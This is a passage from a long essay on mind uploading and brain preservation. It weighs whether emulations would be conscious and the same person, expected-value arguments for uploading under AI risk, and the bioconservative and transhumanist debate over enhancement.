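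Lies, flattery and propaganda can already change what living people want. A rival with access to the computer running an uploaded person could edit that person's wants directly. *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment* (Bradley and Saad, 2025) gives the example of Emma, an imagined emulation based on the brain scans of thousands of volunteers. A company tests her in secret, erasing her memory and adjusting her brain whenever she makes a choice it dislikes. It links unwelcome thoughts to stress and fear until she stops having them. It keeps returning her to the state in which she works best, where she believes she has just woken from a nap after a good vacation. By the end she holds her new values deeply, and they feel like her own. The company also gives her an aversion to reflecting on her values.

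Bradley and Saad wrote the story to show how making an emulation safe could wrong it, but a hostile rival could use the same methods. The aversion to reflection would be especially damaging if an aligned AI relied on asking the emulation what she wants, because she would answer sincerely and never reconsider.

Emma lives through about 10 million years of this in just under two years of real time. Present hardware could not support that. At five times human speed, it would take a million copies of her running on 20 billion H100s, about 500 times the number forecast to exist worldwide at the end of 2026. Coercion at that scale would need far better chips or heavily compressed minds, but a single captive running at five times human speed would still endure 50 years of captivity in a decade.

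Persuasion needs much less computing than this, because a captor can rehearse on a copy of the person. If an argument fails, he can reset the copy and try another without the copy becoming suspicious. Suppose one argument in a thousand would work, and each takes ten minutes of conversation. One copy running at five times human speed can hear 720 arguments a day, or about 5,000 in a week, so the chance that at least one succeeds is over 99 percent. The captor can then use that argument on the original person, who may still be living in a body. It may fail, since her mood and recent experience will differ from the copy's, but an old scan could make even someone who never meant to become digital easier to manipulate.

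Uploaded people would have some defenses that living people lack. If the emulation is deterministic, so that the same starting state and inputs always give the same result, an uploaded person can keep a log of everything that reaches her senses. A trusted second computer can then start from last month's backup, replay the log and compare the result with her present state. Any mismatch would reveal an edit. The check takes as much computing as the month did, and it works only if the attacker has not also altered the log or the backup. It would also miss a change caused by clever conversation, because the replay would include the conversation. She could limit whom she talked to, but if she avoided everyone she had not vetted, she would lose much of the benefit of being influenced by others.

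### Storing people for later

A much simpler use of the same technology would be to store people and revive them later. Christiano suggested this as a last resort, with aligned AI competing on their behalf until the danger had passed. A stored person can't catch a plague or listen to propaganda, and needs little energy. An existing emulation could be stored on tape, but people who hadn't been emulated would have to store their brains.

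The 2024 roadmap *Biostasis* distinguishes two preservation methods. Pure cryopreservation fills the tissue with antifreeze chemicals and cools it until it turns into a glassy solid without forming ice. The process can poison and shrink cells, and the damage would be very hard to repair. The other method fixes the tissue with chemicals first, as for a brain scan. Fixation preserves the brain's structure very well but alters its chemistry, so scanning and emulating the brain is the more natural way to revive the person.

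In 2018 the Brain Preservation Foundation awarded a prize for a pig's brain preserved by fixation followed by cold storage. To win, the wiring of a large mammal's whole brain had to survive in a form that could last more than 100 years. Aurelia Song, who did that work, founded Nectome to offer the procedure to people. In *Less Dead* (Song, 2026), she writes that the procedure must begin within 12 minutes of death, so it can't be used in emergencies. Clients must be terminally ill, travel to Oregon and use medical aid in dying. Nectome would keep their bodies at −32 °C and has no way to revive them. Hoodline's *Portland brain freezing startup plots leap from pig to people* (2026) describes turning preserved tissue back into a mind as speculative and distant.

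Delay before preservation does a lot of damage. Once circulation stops, the small blood vessels that have to carry the preservatives gradually become blocked, according to *How Long Is the Brain Perfusable After Global Ischemia?* (2026). In a case described in *Organ donation and brain preservation after assisted dying* (2026), doctors cooled a woman's body within six hours of her death but could not remove her brain until about 20 hours after she died. Her synapses were still visible under an electron microscope, but the tissue around them was full of holes. High-quality preservation therefore depends on knowing in advance when someone will die.

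Preserving a brain's structure well doesn't prove that it still contains the person's memories. There is good evidence that long-term memory doesn't require continuous brain activity. *Structural brain preservation* (2024) explains that surgeons sometimes cool patients until the brain's electrical activity stops, and the patients wake with their memories and personalities largely intact. *Extending biostasis to pregnancy* (2026) cites an experiment in which roundworms kept a learned behavior after freezing and revival, though no other team has repeated it. The patients and worms were alive afterwards, so neither result shows that someone could read a memory from fixed tissue.

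Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie (2025) surveyed 312 neuroscientists for *What are memories made of?*. About 70 percent agreed that long-term memories consist mainly of lasting changes in which neurons are connected and how strongly. The median estimate was a 41 percent chance that an ideally preserved brain would retain enough information to decode at least some memories. The median was 40 percent for an emulation that reproduced the animal's long-term memory, and 62 percent if researchers had also recorded the living brain beforehand.

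Answers to the decoding question clustered around 10 percent and 75 percent, so relatively few people held the middling view that the median suggests. The median was 30 percent among specialists in how the brain stores memories and 50 percent among other neuroscientists, though the difference could be due to chance. Of the people the team reached, only 12 percent of the specialists and 7 percent of the others replied. Two of the three authors work for organizations involved in preserving brains, but the invitation said only that the survey was about memory, so it should not have attracted enthusiasts for preservation in particular.

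The same neuroscientists' median estimate was that a human emulation would be as likely as not by 2125. If they are right, a brain stored now would have to stay safe for a century. At the table's invented 1 percent annual risk, it has about a 37 percent chance of lasting that long. Multiplying this by the 40 percent chance that the brain holds enough information gives about 15 percent, before allowing for flaws in the preservation or the possibility that nobody chooses to revive her. AI could shorten the wait considerably, but it could also cause a conflict that endangers the storage site.

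Nectome asks its clients what it should do if it is about to lose custody of their bodies, for instance after a change of government. They can choose to be cremated or to stay preserved under someone else's control. A preserved person can't stop anyone from scanning her brain without permission. Cremation makes sense only for someone who fears being revived by the wrong people more than never being revived.

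Christiano expected most people to dislike a world in which humans had to be stored. People want to raise their children and see their friends, and a policy that saved only their eventual influence would make them give up both for an unknown time. With present methods, a government that tried to protect a healthy population this way would also be killing it, with no known way to revive anyone. Many neuroscientists doubt that any memories could be decoded even from an ideally preserved brain.

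Storage also requires more trust in AI than any other form of protection. The parents in Carlsmith's example can check on the guard and change his instructions, but stored humans could do neither. If the AI guarding them had misunderstood what they wanted, they would find out only after it had won, and only if it still chose to wake them.

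## Whether the person survives the move

Backups and spare chips can keep an emulation running, but they make someone less fragile only if the emulation is conscious and is the same person who entered the scanner. The emulation might talk and plan without experiencing anything. Or it might be conscious but a new person, who mistakenly remembers having had a body. A twin identical to a woman in every molecule would have the same kinds of experience as she does, but if someone shot the woman, she would die even though her twin survived.

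Most philosophers doubt that a person would survive uploading. In the 2020 PhilPapers survey of professional philosophers, 1,017 people answered a question about replacing a brain with a digital emulation. About 54 percent accepted or leaned toward the view that this is death, and 28 percent toward the view that it is survival.

### Whether an emulation would be conscious

A conscious being has experiences, such as the taste of coffee or the pain of a stubbed toe. According to functionalism, something is a mental state because of the job it does. Pain, for example, is whatever state results from injury and leads to wincing, distress and a wish for it to stop. On this view, if silicon can do the same job as living tissue, it can be in pain too. Substrate independence is the idea that the same consciousness can exist in different materials.

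The philosopher David Chalmers (2014), in *Mind Uploading*, defends it with a thought experiment. Surgeons replace one of a patient's neurons with a tiny device that responds to every input exactly as the neuron did. Her other neurons receive the same signals as before, so she behaves as before. The surgeons replace a second neuron, then a third, until her head contains only electronics. Throughout, she says that she is conscious, because the signals that control her speech have not changed.

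Her experience must either vanish suddenly, fade, or continue. If it vanishes suddenly, a single replacement must have ended it. The surgeons could have divided that replacement into smaller and smaller steps, until her entire experience depended on one neuron or part of one. If it fades, she will at some stage see dull gray while sincerely insisting that she sees bright red, though her reasoning works perfectly. Chalmers finds both outcomes very hard to believe and concludes that her experience continues.

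A related argument concerns whether her experience would stay the same. Suppose the surgeons keep the neurons she sees with and build an electronic duplicate beside them, with a switch between the two. If the duplicate produced different experiences, the colors she sees would change with every flip of the switch, yet she could never notice or mention it.

Both arguments rely on the patient's beliefs about her own mind. Someone who suspects that electronics cannot be conscious has little reason to trust a belief that electronics helped to produce. The philosopher Nicholas Agar (2011), in *Ray Kurzweil and Uploading*, compares the surgical patient to a person with Alzheimer's disease whose electronic assistant supplies the names she has forgotten. The person with Alzheimer's probably knows about the assistant, but the surgical patient could lose more and more of her mind without noticing, because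 nothing would go wrong to alert her.

In *How to resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, Mogensen (2025) looks for an alternative to consciousness either vanishing suddenly or fading gradually. Consciousness may have vague boundaries, as baldness does, and may depend on brain activity as a whole rather than on each part separately. If so, the patient could pass through a stage at which there is no definite answer to whether she is conscious, without ever being clearly conscious and badly wrong about what she was experiencing.

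Carlsmith doubts that the surgery is possible even in principle. In an interview, ForeCast's *Consciousness and Competition*, he begins with the easier case of a person whose brain turns out to be a gold computer. If someone ran the same algorithm on a silver computer, it should be conscious too, because the person can tell that she is conscious without checking for gold. But a living brain may not be a computer in this sense. Its cells run on a molecule called ATP, and nobody could replace ATP alone, because the rest of the cell depends on its exact properties. Neurons may be just as hard to replace. Carlsmith does not conclude that consciousness must be biological. If surgeons replaced a whole brain with a computer and the patient woke up saying that she felt the same, he would find it most natural to think her conscious.

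### Simulated rain and living cells

John Searle, the best-known critic of the idea that computers could be conscious, imagined himself locked in a room with a rulebook written in English. People pass in notes in Chinese, which he cannot read, and the rulebook tells him which symbols to write in reply. The people outside think they are corresponding with a Chinese speaker, but nobody in the room understands Chinese. Searle concluded that computers understand nothing either, because they too only follow rules for handling symbols. In the 2020 PhilPapers survey, 67 percent of those who answered thought the room does not understand Chinese, and 18 percent thought it does.

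Searle's Chinese room is a better objection to a chatbot than to an emulation, because the room's rulebook reproduces a conversation, while an emulation reproduces the causes inside a brain. Searle anticipated this reply and imagined a man opening and closing valves in a system of water pipes that copies the firing of every neuron in a Chinese speaker's brain. He thought there would still be no understanding. On this view, simulating a brain does not produce thought, any more than simulating a volcano produces an eruption.

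Chalmers agrees that a simulated rainstorm is not wet, but points out that a simulated computer really is a computer. Some properties depend on material and others on organization, and he thinks the replacement argument shows that consciousness depends on organization. Carlsmith thinks that supporters of digital minds dismiss the rainstorm objection too quickly. Anything that does a fork's job is a fork, but a simulated fork cannot pick up a potato. It would need machinery connecting it to the world, and if the whole machine handled food just as a fork does, it would arguably be a fork. An emulation that controls a robot body or talks to people has connections of this kind, so the objection is weaker against it than against a brain model running in isolation.

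Integrated information theory, proposed by the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi, implies that the program a computer runs is irrelevant to whether it is conscious. The theory equates consciousness with how much a system's physical parts affect one another as a whole, beyond what they do separately. In an ordinary computer, each transistor affects only a few others at a time, whatever program is running. Tononi and his colleague Christof Koch therefore argue that such a computer would experience almost nothing even while perfectly simulating a human brain. The theory does not rule out conscious machines. According to *AI and Consciousness*, it could count some current AI systems as slightly conscious and would imply that highly conscious ones are easy to design. To be conscious under this theory, an uploaded person would need hardware whose physical connections resembled a brain's, and the AI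 chips in the earlier cost estimates lack such connections. The theory is disputed, and more than 100 researchers signed a letter in 2023 calling it pseudoscience.

Other critics think consciousness needs life. *Emergent Language as an Approach to Conscious AI* (2026) lists the view that consciousness is tied to the way living things continually produce themselves, and the physicist Roger Penrose's view that it requires quantum processes in tiny tubes inside cells. The neuroscientific critics in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) point to features of brain structure, evolution and the body that current AI lacks. An emulation would have much of the structure but no metabolism. The neuroscientist Anil Seth suggests that feelings may be rooted in the body's constant work of keeping itself alive. If so, uploading would defeat its own purpose, because the need for oxygen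 and food, the weakness it is meant to remove, is part of what makes a person conscious.

The evidence for these biological views is thin. Every being known to be conscious is alive, but each is also made of carbon compounds and descended from other animals, and nobody knows which of these facts matters for consciousness.

### How experts estimate the odds

For *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad (2025) surveyed 67 people in early 2025, mostly specialists in digital minds, AI, philosophy or forecasting. Their median estimate was a 90 percent chance that a computer could in principle have experiences. They gave brain simulations an 88 percent chance and machine learning systems 70 percent. But they thought there was only a 15 percent chance that the first conscious computer system would be a brain simulation, because AI companies are moving much faster. Caviola and Saad warn that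 they probably recruited too many people who find digital minds plausible or important.

Two larger surveys asked about AI rather than emulations. In *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), 582 AI researchers gave a median estimate of 1 percent for the chance that any AI system had subjective experience in 2024, rising to 25 percent by 2034 and 70 percent by 2100. Their median estimate for the chance that no AI system ever would was 10 percent. *We Built a Mirror and Mistook It for a Mind* (2026) reports a 2026 survey of about 250 people by Passos-Ferreira and Chalmers, mainly about consciousness in infants. Only 6 percent counted any current AI systems as conscious, while 39 percent counted some future ones. The survey had no option for people who were unsure, so the other 61 percent includes unsure people as well as those who would say no.

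Doubts about whether today's AI is conscious do not carry over directly to uploaded people. *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (Shiller, Duffy and colleagues, 2026) found that the evidence weighs against consciousness in the language models of 2024, though not decisively. Those models resemble a brain far less than an emulation would. The 88 percent figure is therefore the most relevant one, but it comes from a sympathetic group and assumes somebody can build the emulation properly. Chalmers's argument likewise applies only to a perfect functional copy, not to one whose learning rules are slightly wrong.

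### Whether it would be the same person

If the emulation is conscious, whether the person survives as that emulation depends on what identity requires. According to the bodily view, a person lasts only as long as her living body, or at least her living brain. According to the psychological view, she lasts as long as someone has memories, intentions and a character that developed out of hers. Most versions of this view allow her only one successor at a time. The branching view drops that limit, so one person can continue as two.

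What people think of uploading depends largely on which of these theories they hold. Chalmers cites the 2009 PhilPapers survey, which asked 931 philosophers about a machine that destroys a traveler and builds an exact duplicate elsewhere from new matter. Among those who held a psychological view of identity, 67 percent called this survival and 22 percent death. Among those who held a biological view, 12 percent called it survival and 70 percent death. Eric Olson, a philosopher at the University of Sheffield, points out that the case for moving people into computers rests on the widely held assumption that psychological continuity is what makes someone the same person over time.

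| | Bodily view | Psychological view, one successor only | Branching view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scan that destroys the brain | she dies | she survives | she survives |
| Copy made while she lives | she is the one in the body | neither is her | she continues as both |
| Brain destroyed, two copies made | she dies | neither is her | she continues as both |
| Gradual replacement | she dies, at no clear moment | she survives | she survives |

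The psychological view has a strange consequence when a scanner copies a woman's mind into a computer without harming her. Two people now have her memories and character. If she can have only one successor, she has stopped existing, although nothing has happened to her body or brain. Some philosophers avoid this by saying that she is whichever successor is closest to the original, in this case the one in her body. But then whether she survives in the computer depends on whether somebody has destroyed her body.

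Chalmers turns this case into an argument against destructive scanning. A harmless scan of a man named Dave leaves two people, BioDave and DigiDave. It seems natural that BioDave keeps Dave's house and friends because he is Dave, and that DigiDave is a copy. If DigiDave is not Dave while BioDave is alive, killing BioDave should not turn DigiDave into Dave.

Gradual replacement supports the opposite conclusion. Suppose surgeons replace 1 percent of Dave's brain each month for 100 months. Any single operation seems unlikely to kill him, especially since ordinary brains lose cells and replace their matter all the time. But if he survives each operation, he survives the replacement of his whole brain. The surgeons could then do the same work in a week, an hour or a few seconds. If Dave survives at every speed, it is hard to see why replacing his whole brain at once would kill him. One possible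 answer is that the intermediate stages matter. A ship whose owners replace its planks one by one is arguably still the same ship, while one built from scratch to the same plan is not.

Goldwater argues in *Uploads, Faxes, and You* that a person could move to a computer only if a person were an abstract thing, like a novel, which survives when one copy is burned. But the leading theories of identity treat a person as a particular thing, more like one paper copy. *Branching Is Not a Bug; It's a Feature* uses a similar distinction, between a type and its individual instances, to defend the idea that people can branch. Restoring last week's backup saves a person if she is like a novel, but if she is like a paper copy, it replaces her with someone who resembles her, no matter how many backups exist.

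### Parfit and Cerullo on splitting

Michael Cerullo defends the branching view with an example from brain surgery. Surgeons sometimes remove or disconnect one half of a brain to stop severe epilepsy, and the patient survives with the other half. Suppose surgeons could instead separate the halves and keep both working. The patient would have survived as either half if the other had died. Cerullo thinks that she continues as both, since what happens to one half should not decide whether she lives on in the other. He proposes that a person's consciousness continues in anything that preserves at least half of her psychological structure. An emulation would qualify, whether or not the original brain survived.

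Cerullo finds support in patients whose surgeons cut the main bundle of fibers between the brain's halves. In some experiments, each half seems to have thoughts of its own, though researchers still disagree about whether these patients really have two streams of consciousness. His threshold of one half is also partly arbitrary, since brains happen to have two halves. Branching also raises a logical problem, because if Dave is identical to both BioDave and DigiDave, they must be identical to each other, but one can have a headache while the other does not. A defender of branching can avoid this problem by distinguishing continuing as someone from being identical to them.

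In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit had drawn the more radical conclusion from such cases that identity is not what matters in survival. People have reason to care instead about whether someone in the future will have memories, intentions and a character connected to theirs in the right way. In ordinary life this connection always accompanies identity, because people don't split. If a person did split, each successor would have the connection that matters, even though neither would be identical to the original. On this view a faithful emulation would be about as good as ordinary survival, and a less faithful one would be correspondingly worse.

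Parfit's view is hard to accept when you imagine being the person who was copied. Suppose BioDave survives a harmless scan on Monday and learns that someone will kill him painlessly on Friday. DigiDave has all of Dave's memories up to Monday, so by Parfit's reasoning BioDave loses little more than four days. Most people in his position would be terrified. A follower of Parfit can reply that this fear evolved in a world without copies and is a poor guide to cases like this one. But if killing BioDave on Friday is as bad as it seems to him, destroying his brain during the scan on Monday would have been just as bad.

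Chalmers leans toward thinking that people survive destructive uploading, but is unsure enough that he would hesitate to undergo it. He considers gradual uploading the safest kind and would happily accept it, but nobody knows how to replace a living person's neurons one at a time.

### Agar's wager when staying human is dangerous

Agar argues that people should refuse to upload even if they think it would probably work. He compares the choice to betting on either Searle or the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who expects uploaded people to be conscious and vastly more intelligent.

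| | Kurzweil is right | Searle is right |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the living brain | alive, with modest enhancements | alive, with modest enhancements |
| Upload and destroy the brain | alive, with far greater enhancements | dead |

Suppose a healthy woman thinks there is an 80 percent chance that Kurzweil is right and she would survive uploading. Agar says the remaining 20 percent should stop her. To most people, $100 million is not a hundred times as good as $1 million, because the first million already buys much of what they want. Similarly, modest enhancements would already give her good health and a long life, so the extra powers of an uploaded mind are not worth a one-in-five chance of death.

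*Searle's Wager*, a reply to Agar, objects that people cannot avoid every action that might kill them, because many ordinary actions carry some risk. This defeats a rule against taking any risk of death, but a 20 percent risk is far higher than the risk of driving to work. In a contest with machines, the greater weakness of Agar's argument is that his table assumes a person who keeps her brain will survive. He expects medicine to cure most diseases before uploading becomes possible. He accepts that someone with terminal cancer might reasonably gamble on uploading, and if Critch's forecast is right, nearly everybody is in that patient's position.

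Let *q* be her chance of surviving as a biological human, *p* the chance that uploading preserves her, and *s* the chance that an uploaded person then survives the same dangers. If she cares only about survival, uploading is the better bet when

*p* × *s* > *q*

Suppose a person's odds match Critch's figures, with a 15 percent chance of survival, a 50 percent chance of slow extinction by pollution or war, and a 35 percent chance of losing control of an early AGI. If uploaded people would survive everything except the loss of control, *q* is 0.15 and *s* is 0.65, so uploading is the better bet if *p* is above about 23 percent. If she thinks the emulation has an 80 percent chance of being conscious, and a 60 percent chance of being her if it is, *p* is 0.48. Uploading would then give her a 31 percent chance of survival, about twice her chance if she stayed as she was.

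The example overstates the case for uploading, because a war could also destroy power stations and chip factories, and because *p* leaves out the chance that the emulation is badly made. It also depends heavily on Critch's pessimism. If *q* were 0.9 and *s* were 0.95, *p* would have to be above about 0.95, and the arguments about consciousness and identity do not justify that much confidence.

Even a pessimist would usually do better to wait before uploading. A woman with ten safe years ahead of her gains nothing by destroying her brain today if she can still upload later. The sensible time to upload is when death is close. But people who upload only when they are dying will have been fragile for most of their competition with machines.

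A harmless scan would make the choice much easier. In Critch's safe future she would survive in her own body, and in the polluted one her copy would give her another chance. Her total chance of survival would be 0.15 + 0.5 × 0.48, or 39 percent, which is higher than with either choice alone. She would still face the risks of having a copy, such as theft.

### If uploading does not preserve anyone

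A risk that is acceptable for one person may be unacceptable for humanity. If a million people have an operation that works 48 percent of the time, about 480,000 of them survive. Uploading a million people with *p* at 0.48 is different, because *p* mostly reflects uncertainty about general facts, such as whether computers can be conscious. Nearly all of the million survive if those facts are favorable and the emulations are good, and otherwise none do. The expected number of survivors is the same, but if everyone uploaded by the same method, there would be a 52 percent chance of losing everyone.

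The first volunteers could not warn others if uploading had failed to preserve them, because an emulation would report feeling fine even if it had no experiences. Chalmers predicts that people will accept uploading once their friends and relatives have done it and behave normally. He is probably right, but people would be just as convinced if uploading had killed those friends and relatives.

If the emulations were conscious but were new people, everyone who uploaded would have died and left behind a population that remembered their lives. Some might accept this, as parents accept that their children will outlive them, but uploading would not have protected anyone alive today. If the emulations were not conscious, nobody would be left, even though the emulations would go on running companies, writing to one another and describing the project as a success. Whether the emulations would still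 pursue human goals is a separate question, since a successor can share a dead person's values.

A cautious society would therefore not upload everyone, even if it thought uploading was probably the better choice. Some people would have to stay biological in case that judgment rested on a philosophical mistake, and they would still need clean air and protection from plagues.

### Changes that keep the living brain

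Vaccines, gene therapy and artificial hearts avoid these problems. The patient keeps her living brain and her memories, so on nearly every theory she is the same person afterwards. If her identity depends on her body as a whole, she might not be the same person with her brain in a fully mechanical body, but she would be with a new heart. Agar's wager is also compatible with any enhancement that leaves the biological brain in control.

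Implants that replace part of the brain are harder to judge. Agar thinks people would accept electronic replacements for peripheral functions, such as processing what they see, but should stop before replacing the parts responsible for conscious thought. Nobody knows exactly where those parts begin. A brain-computer interface that only reads signals from living neurons doesn't raise this problem. Chalmers thinks a person could survive even a complete overhaul of her way of thinking if it happened gradually and each stage was continuous with the last.

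Whether people who store their brains survive depends on how they are revived. Repairing and restarting the original brain would be like waking a patient from a long coma, and even most people who hold the bodily view could accept that as survival. Scanning the brain and running an emulation, which is more likely after chemical fixation, raises all the doubts about uploading.

Embryo editing changes a body before it has a mind, so there are no memories or experiences to lose, and embryo selection doesn't change anyone.

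## What counts as a human-centered value, and which such values survive a change of body

Whether human-centered values survive a change of body depends on what "human-centered" means, and is a separate question from whether the person survives. Dale and Saad, in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, call "human values" a flexible expression whose meaning people often leave to intuition. It has at least three meanings, and whether a successor counts as having human values depends on which one is used.

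### Three readings and five test cases

On the biological reading, human-centered values are about living humans and their way of life, including meals, families, old age and the company of other living things. On the wants reading, they are the wants and moral dispositions that humans have, such as a sense of fairness or a dislike of loneliness, no matter who has them now. On the choice reading, they require that humans decide what happens, whatever they decide. In Carlsmith's example of the parents who hire a guard, the biological reading is about the children, the wants reading is about the parents' care for them, and the choice reading is about the parents' power to give the guard orders.

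A settler on Mars might resist radiation because doctors edited her genes when she was an embryo. She is a living human, though she spends her life in sealed rooms. Her wants are ordinary if the edit did not affect her brain, but that is uncertain because the tardigrade protein Dsup alters the activity of other genes. She makes her own choices, though someone else decided to give her a body suited to Mars.

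A cyborg who leaves most of her thinking to an AI still has a living brain and her own wants, but the AI makes many of her choices. If it makes 1,000 decisions a day for her and she spends an hour reviewing them at three minutes each, she sees only 20, or 2 percent. Forethought, a research organization, argues for handing many decisions to AI because AI should come to make them much better than people do. That may be right, but she could be living well under decisions she had no part in.

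A faithful emulation keeps the original's psychology by definition, so she passes on the wants reading. On the choice reading, she passes if she controls her own computers and if a human mind counts as human without a human body. On the biological reading, she is not among those the value is meant to protect, though she may still care about living humans.

Editing an emulation can leave her values mostly intact, as when it removes her need for sleep, or change them a great deal, as when it removes her wish for friends. It also matters whether she asked for the edit or her owner imposed it.

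The last case is an AI trained on one person's writings. In *Human Compatible*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell (2019) wants machines to learn to predict which life each person would prefer, while treating those predictions as uncertain. He adds that a machine need not adopt the motives it studies, just as criminologists don't become criminals. The AI could therefore learn that a woman loved her brother, and act on her wishes for him, without loving him itself. After she died, nobody could correct its mistakes about her.

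The table assumes that everyone now alive has become, or given way to, the successor in question.

| Successor | Biological reading | Wants reading | Choice reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiation-resistant settler | mostly passes | passes if the edit spares the brain | passes, in a body others chose |
| Cyborg who leaves thinking to an AI | passes | passes | fails unless she can check and overrule it |
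| Faithful emulation | fails | passes | passes if she controls her computers |
| Edited emulation | fails | depends on the edit | depends on who made the edit |
| AI trained on one person's writings | fails | predicts the wants, may not have them | fails once the person is gone |

On the biological reading, making humans more robust conflicts with the goal of keeping them biological. Enhancements that keep a person biological leave her with most of her fragility, while uploading frees her from needing air and food but ends her biological life. On the choice reading, the type of body hardly matters. An emulation who runs her own affairs does better by that standard than a biological human who approves whatever her AI suggests.

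Defining human-centered values as whatever humans want seems to favor uploading the most, but that definition needs a way to exclude some wants. Dale and Saad doubt that human preferences are the right target for AI, because some people are sociopaths and sadists. A perfect copy of a cruel man would keep his cruelty, and removing it would make the copy less like him but better for other people.

Anyone who adopts the wants reading also has to say how much change it allows. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist known for predicting catastrophe, argues that human value is fragile. If a powerful successor had every human want except a dislike of boredom, it might fill the future with one excellent experience, repeated forever. He reasons that two sets of goals can agree in all ordinary cases and still lead to very different outcomes when somebody pursues one of them with enormous power.

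In an essay on this argument, Carlsmith points out that it applies to humans as well as machines. Some of his friends would accept endless bliss in a simulation. If tiny differences in values ruin everything, those friends are as dangerous to Yudkowsky as an AI would be, and a woman who reads a book or falls in love becomes dangerous to her earlier self. Carlsmith takes this as a reason to distrust the strict version, and thinks plenty of humans would do far better with the future than a paperclip-maker. A sensible wants reading should tolerate at least as much variety as people already show, though it should tolerate less in a successor who will control everything than in one among billions.

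### Altering what you meant to protect

Someone who loves an old wooden house and fears fire could replace every board with concrete, but she would lose the house she wanted to save. Critics of the proposal to rebuild humans similarly argue that altering something you value does not protect it. The philosopher G. A. Cohen defended a general form of this attitude, arguing that people have reason to keep a particular valuable thing even when they could replace it with something somewhat better.

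The force of the objection depends on what is altered and why the original was valued. Vaccinating a child is like treating a wooden house with fire retardant, and nobody thinks the child is lost. For anyone who values living humans, emulation is more like replacing the house with a concrete one, but someone who values human wants and friendships may think it saves nearly everything. Defenders of uploading often reply that a concrete house is better than ashes, which persuades only people who see in it something they valued in the wooden one. On the biological reading, even certain extinction would be no reason to upload, unless the uploaded people could later bring living humans back, for instance from stored embryos.

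Russell has a different objection to merging with machines, which Kurzweil and Musk propose. He thinks the technical obstacles might be overcome, because brains learn by themselves to use cochlear implants and robot arms. But if people need brain surgery just to survive a threat from their own technology, he writes, "perhaps we've made a mistake somewhere along the line."

The remark is strongest against people who still control what gets built. Nobody designed smallpox, so people had to change their own immunity, but they can still decide not to build machines that would make surgery necessary. The remark applies less well to a country whose rival has already built those machines. Building them would have been a mistake for humanity as a whole, but surgery might still be that country's best remaining option.

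### The bioconservative case

Bioconservatives oppose using technology to change human nature. Transhumanists want enhancements to be widely available, and would let individuals decide whether to use them and parents decide for their children. Most of the debate between them predates modern AI, so it concerns whether enhancement is good in itself, not whether people need it to compete.

The bioethicist Leon Kass (2003) thinks people would be uneasy about enhancements even if they were safe and everyone could have them. He therefore sets aside the usual complaints that enhancement would be unsafe, unfair or available only to the rich, because they don't explain this deeper unease. He asks whether readers would want to live in Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World* if they could belong to its highest caste.

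Kass builds on an argument by the philosopher Michael Sandel, who thinks enhancement expresses a wish to remake everything to suit human purposes. He argues that people with this wish fail to see that their talents are partly gifts, which they did not make and do not fully own. Sandel has also argued that people who regard their talents as luck are more willing to share with those who were less lucky.

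Kass agrees, but finds the argument incomplete. Nature's gifts include malaria and Alzheimer's disease, and people can't decide from gratitude alone which gifts to refuse. Enhancement is a loss only if particular parts of human nature are good, and he suggests several candidates, including natural procreation, the rise and fall of the life cycle, and mortality.

His second argument is about the means of enhancement. A person who faces her fears can understand how doing so makes her braver. A drug would act on her without her taking part, and she would feel the result without understanding it in human terms. As Kass puts it, "A drug to induce fearlessness does not produce courage." This is a serious objection to editing an emulation's character, and also to a cyborg letting an AI do her thinking. It barely applies to an artificial heart or a gene that protects against radiation, because what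 these provide was never achieved through effort. Kass himself accepts drugs that steady a surgeon's hand.

The political scientist Francis Fukuyama worries about equality. He holds that all humans share an essential quality, which he calls "Factor X", that entitles them to a higher moral status than the rest of nature, and that liberal democracy depends on people recognizing this quality in one another. Infants, disabled people or anyone without enhancements might be the first to lose their equal standing if some people had engineered natures.

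The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas argues that genetic design damages the relation between parent and child. A daughter who, like the Mars settler, was designed by her parents can't challenge their choice of genes the way she can challenge her upbringing. If she learns that they designed her, she may feel that her life is less her own, and she and her parents can never be equals in the way that free people normally are.

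Nicholas Agar makes a milder case in *Humanity's End* (2010). He accepts moderate enhancement but rejects radical enhancement, which would take people far beyond current human abilities. In his view, some experiences are valuable to members of one species but not to those of another. A woman who enjoys playing the piano badly with her friends has something valuable, even if a vastly improved mind would see no value in it. If she became that mind, she would exchange what is good for her for what is good for somebody very different. Agar's case is harder to dismiss because he doesn't have to claim that human nature is sacred or that posthumans would be inferior.

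The same reasoning seems to count against growing up. A six-year-old who grows up gives up games she loves for pleasures that bore her now, such as conversation and wine. Agar can answer that growing up is part of a human life and that older people can guide her through it. The first people to enhance themselves radically would have no one to guide them who had already made the change.

### Bostrom's defense of posthuman dignity

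The best-known reply is *In Defense of Posthuman Dignity*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2005). He distinguishes dignity as moral status, the right to a basic level of respect, from dignity as being worthy and admirable. He argues that posthumans, the far more capable beings people might become, could have dignity in both senses.

Bostrom argues that Fukuyama treats respect as a fixed quantity, so that extending it to newcomers takes it from someone else. Western societies have extended full moral status to men without property, to women and to people who are not white, and he sees no reason why including posthumans would lower anyone else's. As for worthiness, he points out that the rulers in *Brave New World* deliberately stunted people's minds, which is the opposite of the enhancement transhumanists propose.

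Bostrom replies to Habermas that a child whose genes come from chance didn't choose them either, and that better health and a wider range of talents would usually give her more choices. In the 1970s, critics wrongly predicted that children conceived by in vitro fertilization would suffer severe psychological damage when they learned how they were conceived. Bostrom suspects a double standard, because if playing Mozart to pregnant women made their children more musical, nobody would call for a ban on the grounds that a child might someday feel programmed by her parents.

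The New Atlantis' *Commentary on Bostrom* criticizes his account of dignity for leaving aside what dignity ultimately rests on. It adds that Bostrom uses the philosopher Aurel Kolnai's description of dignity but ignores passages in which Kolnai warns against the sort of posthuman world Bostrom imagines.

Bostrom's broadest argument is that human nature has always been changing. People now read, live in cities, fly and, by his figure, live three times as long as their Stone Age ancestors. A hunter-gatherer might already regard them as posthuman, yet they have not lost their moral status. *Should we modify future persons and our entire species genetically* (Cambridge University Press, 2022) makes the biological version of this argument. It criticizes "genetic essentialism", which treats the present human genome as permanent although mutation keeps changing it.

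This refutes anyone who opposes a change merely because it is a change, but it does much less to show that the next one is harmless. People judge the move from hunting to farming by values that farming societies gave them, so their approval is weak evidence, and we can't ask the hunters whether they would have approved. People also still ate, slept, raised helpless children and died after every earlier change, and emulation would be the first to remove all of that at once.

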